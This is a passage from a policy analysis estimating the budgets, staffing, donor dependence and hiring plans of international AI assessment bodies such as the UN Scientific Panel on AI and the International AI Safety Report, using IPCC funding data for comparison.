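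A cap on each donor's share costs much more. In 2024, the United States gave the IPCC CHF 1.445 million and all other donors together gave CHF 3.845 million. Under a 20% cap, the United States could have given at most CHF 961,000, a quarter of the others' total, and the IPCC would have had to refuse the other CHF 484,000. The table applies the same method to every donor above the cap.

| Largest share allowed | Income refused in 2023 | Income refused in 2024 |
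|---|---|---|
| 25% | CHF 1.26 million (14%) | CHF 0.16 million (3%) |
| 20% | CHF 1.73 million (20%) | CHF 0.48 million (9%) |
| 15% | CHF 2.64 million (30%) | CHF 0.77 million (14%) |
| 10% | CHF 3.88 million (44%) | CHF 1.42 million (27%) |

The cost was higher in 2023 because the European Union alone supplied 36% of contributions. A strict cap would therefore have reduced the IPCC's income every year to protect it from a loss that might never happen. A cap would also be impractical for a new body. The UN Panel's report names four donors, and they could meet a 25% cap only if they all gave the same amount. A better rule would let the body accept larger gifts but require it to put anything above 25% of annual income into its reserve. The body would not depend on its largest donor for running costs, and it would have savings if that donor left.

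Multi-year pledges trade some income for certainty. Suppose a government gives $1 million a year, with a 20% chance after each payment that it stops for good. The body can expect $2.95 million over four years. A firm pledge of $740,000 a year would bring in about the same, so the body could accept up to 26% less each year without losing money on average. France made a multi-year pledge to the IPCC in 2018 and paid about CHF 1.17 million in each of the next four years. In 2020, when the IPCC recorded only CHF 4.1 million in new contributions, the French payment added more than a quarter to that amount. The IPCC's chair again asked for predictable multi-year funding in Lima, according to the IPCC (2026).

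Money the body puts into a reserve can't fund its current work. For a body that spends $10 million a year, a six-month reserve is $5 million. Building it over five years would take $1 million a year, enough to pay almost three technical experts at IFP's rate. A large balance can also make donors less generous, because the need looks less urgent. The body could avoid both problems by asking its founding governments to pay for the reserve at the start, separately from the annual budget, and by publishing the level at which it would begin to cut spending.

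The last safeguard is to separate donors from authors. Donors would pay into a common pool and see the report when everyone else does, and the people who raise the money would have no say over subjects, writers or findings. The body would mainly lose gifts earmarked for particular purposes. In the first half of 2025, at least 10% of the IPCC's income was earmarked, including Australia's payment for the unit in Malaysia. Some of these donors might have given the same money without conditions, so the IPCC would probably have lost no more than about 10% of its income from the earmarked gifts it identified.

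The barrier would also require separate staff. At the UN's digital office, the same managers now deal with donors and scientists. Moving the fundraising to another UN office would take perhaps one extra post, costing about $213,000 a year at the IPCC's average cost per post. Bengio and Ressa could still explain the Panel's work to governments, but they should not negotiate gifts. A chair who has just asked a government for money may find it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses that government.

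## Add up the budget for three versions of the body

On central assumptions, a report-only body needs about $5.8 million a year in cash, a checking body $10.8 million and a testing body $28.6 million. Staff costs make up more than 70% of each total, so the number of staff affects the budget more than any other assumption.

### How many people each version needs

A reasonable first guess is 25 full-time equivalents (FTE) for a report-only body, 40 for a checking body and 100 for a testing body. All three figures look rather high compared with the number of staff real organisations use.

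The Safety Report probably used between 14 and 25 FTE. The lower figure assumes that its 14 secretariat staff worked half time and its writers supplied 6.9 FTE. The higher figure assumes that the secretariat and the nine main writers all worked full time. The UN Panel managed with a secretariat of about nine FTE, partly because its unpaid members did work that paid support staff do at the IPCC. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly that a volunteer in each of the seven working groups kept it on schedule and made sure drafts circulated. Another group of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions.

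Bengio also said that most members attended two or three meetings a week. If each lasted 90 minutes, meetings took 3 to 4.5 hours a week, about all the time given by someone who contributes a tenth of a working week. The budgets below therefore assume that 40 unpaid members give 20% of their time and staff do the coordination.

With that help, 18 paid staff should be enough for a report-only body:

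- seven writers, one for each subject area
- two technical analysts who can judge the quality of a test
- two people for editing and fact-checking
- three for meetings, travel and reviewers' comments
- four for leadership, finance, fundraising and communications.

A checking body would add the ten technical staff estimated earlier and two people to manage the checks and negotiate with developers, for a total of 30. A testing body would have 40 testers instead of ten, and 12 managers, lawyers, recruiters and liaison officers instead of two, for a total of 70.

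Forty testers could probably cover eight leading models a year, one more than Epoch AI's recent average. If ten people spend eight weeks on each model, the tests take 15 FTE. Placing a team of six inside each of five developers for four months takes another 10. That leaves 15 to build new tests, maintain the harness and protect secrets. Allowing for turnover, the body would need about 49 technical posts to keep 40 filled.

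### The three budgets

The table shows the central estimate for each version in millions of US dollars a year.

| Item | Report-only | Checking | Testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | Cost per post from the IPCC's budget, estimated numbers |
| Technical staff | 0.7 | 4.2 | 14.7 | IFP's published cost per person, estimated numbers |
| Meetings and translation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | IPCC's published travel rate, assumed translation cost |
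| Test runs | Under 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Epoch AI's published spending limit, assumed number of tests |
| Human baselines | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Estimate |
| Premises and security | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | Assumption |
| Reserve | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10% of the rows above |
| **Cash cost** | **5.8** | **10.8** | **28.6** | |
| Donated labour and services | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.4 | Estimate |
| **Full cost** | **8.0** | **13.7** | **33.0** | |

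An ordinary post costs $213,000 and a technical one $350,000. The technical figure already includes office space, so the premises row covers offices only for ordinary staff, at $20,000 each. That row also includes security and computers, at $80,000, $240,000 and $1.44 million for the three versions of the body. These three amounts are the least certain in the table.

Two meetings of the 40 experts and 30 trips to a launch would cost $618,000 at the IPCC's rates, and translating the summaries would cost $200,000. The checking body repeats ten tests a year, and the testing body runs ten tests on each of eight models. The budget allows $20,400 for each test, which is what Epoch AI's mathematics test can cost. The checking body also pays for one human baseline a year, while the testing body pays for four, plus a tenth of the cost of a shared study of month-long tasks. Putting 10% of annual spending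 into the reserve each year would build up six months' spending in five years.

The largest donation is the members' time, worth $1.7 million. Reviewers' time and free meeting venues bring total donations to $2.2 million. A checking body also needs about two FTE from developers to answer its questions. A testing body needs about five FTE, one at each company that hosts its evaluators, plus about $420,000 worth of time on a national supercomputer.

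The next table gives a range for the cash cost. The low case budgets $266,000 for each technical post, the estimated cost of a mid-career post at the UK AI Security Institute, and halves every item except staff and the reserve. The high case uses the first guess at staff numbers and doubles the items that the low case halves.

| | Report-only | Checking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: staff (technical staff) | 12 (1) | 20 (8) | 50 (30) |
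| Low: cash cost | $3.5 million | $6.1 million | $16.4 million |
| Central: staff (technical staff) | 18 (2) | 30 (12) | 70 (42) |
| Central: cash cost | $5.8 million | $10.8 million | $28.6 million |
| High: staff (technical staff) | 25 (4) | 40 (16) | 100 (60) |
| High: cash cost | $9.1 million | $15.7 million | $44.1 million |

Ordinary staff are the largest item for a report-only body, at 59% of the cash cost. In a checking body, technical staff cost slightly more than all other staff, and in a testing body they take up half the budget. Test runs make up 2% of a checking body's budget and 6% of a testing body's.

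### How much of the cost donors see

A host can greatly reduce the cash cost by lending staff, but the full cost stays the same. For example, Britain's £720,000 contract with Mila for the Safety Report (about $968,000) was to employ the people who would deliver the report, including technical specialists to write it, according to *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the UK's science department, DSIT.

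At the IPCC's average cost per post, the contract would pay for four and a half people for a year. If the report used between 14 and 25 FTE, the labour was worth between $3.0 million and $5.4 million, and the contract would cover between a fifth and a third of that. A government that budgeted only the value of the contract for a similar report would run out of money within months.

The UN Panel's costs are even harder to determine, because it borrows its secretariat from several UN bodies. Nine full-time-equivalent staff and 20% of the members' time would be worth $3.6 million a year. That is less than half the full cost of the report-only body in the table, but the $3.6 million excludes travel and translation.

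### What happens when one assumption changes

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the central case. The figures are cash costs in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Report-only | Checking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 10.8 | 28.6 |
| Each technical post costs twice as much | 6.6 | 15.4 | 44.8 |
| Test runs cost 3 times as much | 5.8 | 11.2 | 32.1 |
| Test runs cost 18 times as much | 5.8 | 14.5 | 58.5 |
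| National institutes run the tests | 5.8 | 8.4 | 10.8 |

Changes in technical costs would barely affect the budget of a report-only body, but doubling the cost of technical posts would add 57% to the budget of a testing body. The testing body may have to pay close to double for those posts if developers' salaries keep rising.

Test runs are a minor cost today, but a 13-fold rise would make them the largest item in the testing body's budget, ahead of staff. At the yearly rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, that would take a little over two years if costs rose 3-fold a year and less than one if they rose 18-fold. The body could fix the amount it spends on runs, but it would then run fewer tests as prices rose. For $1.6 million it can run 80 tests a year at present prices, about 27 if prices triple, and four if they rise 18-fold.

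If national institutes ran the tests, a testing body could shrink to the size of a checking body and save $17.8 million a year. A checking body could save $2.4 million by giving up its runs, its baselines and five of its ten testers, but it would need the other five to read the institutes' records. The institutes would have to pay for the tests, though they already do some of this work. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before their public release, so Britain's extra spending would mostly be on staff time to document and share the results.

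If a donor that supplies 40% of income left, a report-only body would lose $2.3 million a year, a checking body $4.3 million and a testing body $11.4 million. Each body could cover the shortfall from a full reserve for nearly 18 months if it stopped paying into that reserve. After only one year of saving, the reserve would last about three and a half months, too short a time to find another donor or let staff go in an orderly way. The testing body would have to cut the equivalent of 25 technical posts, more than half of the total.

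A new UN body on AI has to plan for this from the start. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 117 countries voted in favour. The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States has given the IPCC more money than any other country has. If it does not fund the Panel, any other large donor would supply a bigger share of the Panel's income.

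### How the totals compare with published figures

The closest published estimates for a testing body are IFP's for CAISI: $26 million a year for a basic service and $84 million for a full one. The lower figure is close to the $28.6 million estimated here, but this only weakly confirms it because both estimates use the same cost per technical employee.

The UK institute's budget is a more independent check. The institute spends about $444,000 per staff member, including grants and computing, whereas the testing body would spend $409,000. The institute's total of $89 million is three times as high as the testing body's because it employs almost three times as many people. It also does work that the international body would not, such as funding outside research. If governments expected the body to match the institute, this estimate would be far too low.

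*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* leaves open how its consortium would raise money. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention developer fees, government subsidies, a mix of the two, and the system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries pay in proportion to the size of their economies but each has one vote. Countries with larger economies have sometimes sought influence to match their payments, mostly without success. The consortium would mainly set priorities, accredit evaluators and coordinate their tests, so the checking body's $10.8 million is probably a better guide to its cost than the testing body's budget.

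The UN panel proposed by Morse and colleagues would cost about $8.0 million a year under the assumptions below, almost 40% more than the report-only body, mostly because of the additional staff. Its council of 40 governments would meet three times a year and its expert committee monthly. The estimate assumes that each council meeting lasts two days and costs CHF 30,000 a day to run, the rate the IPCC budgets for meetings of its elected leadership, and that the body pays for 40 journeys to each one. It also assumes that the expert committee meets in person only twice a year, that the body employs 26 people to handle its nine scheduled documents a year, and that the allowances for offices, translation and the reserve are the same as in the central case. Involving governments is fairly cheap on these assumptions, since the council's meetings would cost $825,000, about 10% of the total.

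None of these amounts is large by the standards of government spending on AI. The two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park cost the British science department £27.7 million (about $37 million), according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That would fund the report-only body for more than six years or the testing body for 15 months.

### What to hire and buy first

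The order of hiring matters because technical staff take about nine months to recruit and train. If the body advertises for engineers on its first day, they will be fully useful only shortly before the first annual report. The table shows a hiring sequence for the first two years.

| Period | Staff | Agreements and purchases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Director, finance officer | Host agreement, visa rules, two years' funding | Rules on conflicts of interest, dissent and corrections |
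| Months 1 to 6 | Expert members, writers, meeting staff, technical analysts | Subscriptions to models, translators | Scope of the report, published method |
| Months 7 to 12 | First four engineers, security officer | Test harness, secure storage, first contracts with developers | First annual report |
| Months 13 to 18 | Remaining checkers, first specialist testers | Money for test runs, isolated computers | Six-month update, first repeated tests |
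| Months 19 to 24 | Remaining testers | Human baselines, early access to models | Second annual report, first tests of the body's own |

A report-only body can stop after the second row and fill any remaining posts. A checking body needs everything except the specialist testers, the isolated computers and the early access.

Before its first report, the body needs writers, a fact-checker, published declarations of interest, a way to record disagreement and someone with the authority to correct errors. It does not need testers or its own processors by then. If it wants to check one or two of the report's decisive claims, it should borrow engineers from a national institute.

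Hiring 42 technical staff in two years is ambitious but possible. By May 2024, about six months after its launch, AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team and had released its testing software, Inspect. It had a head start because it took over an existing government task force. It could also sponsor visas and offer special allowances under one country's rules, whereas an international body would first have to negotiate those arrangements. But the new body can save several months of engineering by building its harness on Inspect, as Epoch AI did.

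The expert members also need staggered terms. All 40 members of the UN Panel serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. If the Panel continues to publish each May and few members stay on, a new group would have only three months to finish a report it did not plan. A new body could avoid this by dividing its first members equally among terms of two, three and four years.

If hiring is slow and posts fill at an even pace during the first year, the body will spend only about half of its staff budget. A checking body would have $4.0 million left over, four-fifths of a six-month reserve. Donors often take back unspent money, so the founding agreement should let the body keep it. That money would make the body much safer if a large donor left in the second year.

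### How to tell that a body is under-resourced

Outsiders rarely see an assessment body's accounts, but they can look for four signs of trouble. The warning levels in the table are judgements. For example, even a well-run technical team can lose almost a fifth of its capacity to normal turnover, so vacancies become worrying only above that level.

| Sign | Warning level | UN Panel | Safety Report |
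|---|---|---|---|
| Time between a leading model's release and its assessment | Over 6 months | Under 3 months at best, about 10 at worst | Up to 16 months if the next edition comes out in June 2027 |
| Main claims about models that someone independent has checked | Under half | Unknown | Unknown |
| Empty technical posts | Over a quarter | No testing posts to fill | No testing posts to fill |
| Dependence on one donor or one developer's access | Over 25% of income, or one developer for a main finding | Four donors, amounts unpublished | Mostly Britain |

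The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. Its preliminary report cites one that Anthropic published less than three months earlier, on 7 April 2026, about its model Claude Mythos Preview. But the next annual report is due in May 2027, about ten months after the release of a model that came out in early July. A thematic brief could shorten that delay.

The Safety Report's gap could be longer. Its latest edition came out in February 2026, and if the next one isn't ready until the Geneva summit in June 2027, about nine models will have taken the lead in between. The team filled a similar gap in 2025 with two interim updates, so the lack of a public commitment to fund a third edition is more worrying than the gap.

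Neither body makes it easy to count independently checked claims. The UN Panel relied on Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, and a reader would have to look up every reference to find out how common this is. To solve the problem, the writers could label each main claim about a model "developer only", "tested by others" or "repeated". They already need this information to judge the evidence.

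An outsider can learn more about a body that never planned to test anything by asking who would check a disputed result, and how soon, than by looking at its vacancies. The Safety Report's team could at least ask colleagues at the UK institute that houses its secretariat. The UN Panel would have to find a willing institute or rely on members who have the skills and the time.

The Safety Report is the clearest case of dependence on one donor. Britain employs most of its secretariat and paid for the contract with Mila, so the project would probably stop, at least for a while, if the British government lost interest. Outsiders can't tell whether one of the UN Panel's four donors supplies most of its money, because the amounts are not public, an omission that Tucker and colleagues criticised.

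How much an assessment depends on a developer granting access varies with the subject. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach depended on it heavily, because it drew on an investigation that OpenAI could have refused.

Public requests for small amounts of money are another warning that a body's budget is insecure. In June, Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly that the Panel's three-day meeting in Madrid had been vital to the report. He asked the governments that will receive the Panel's findings to keep paying for such meetings. A meeting of 40 experts costs about $234,000 at the IPCC's rates.
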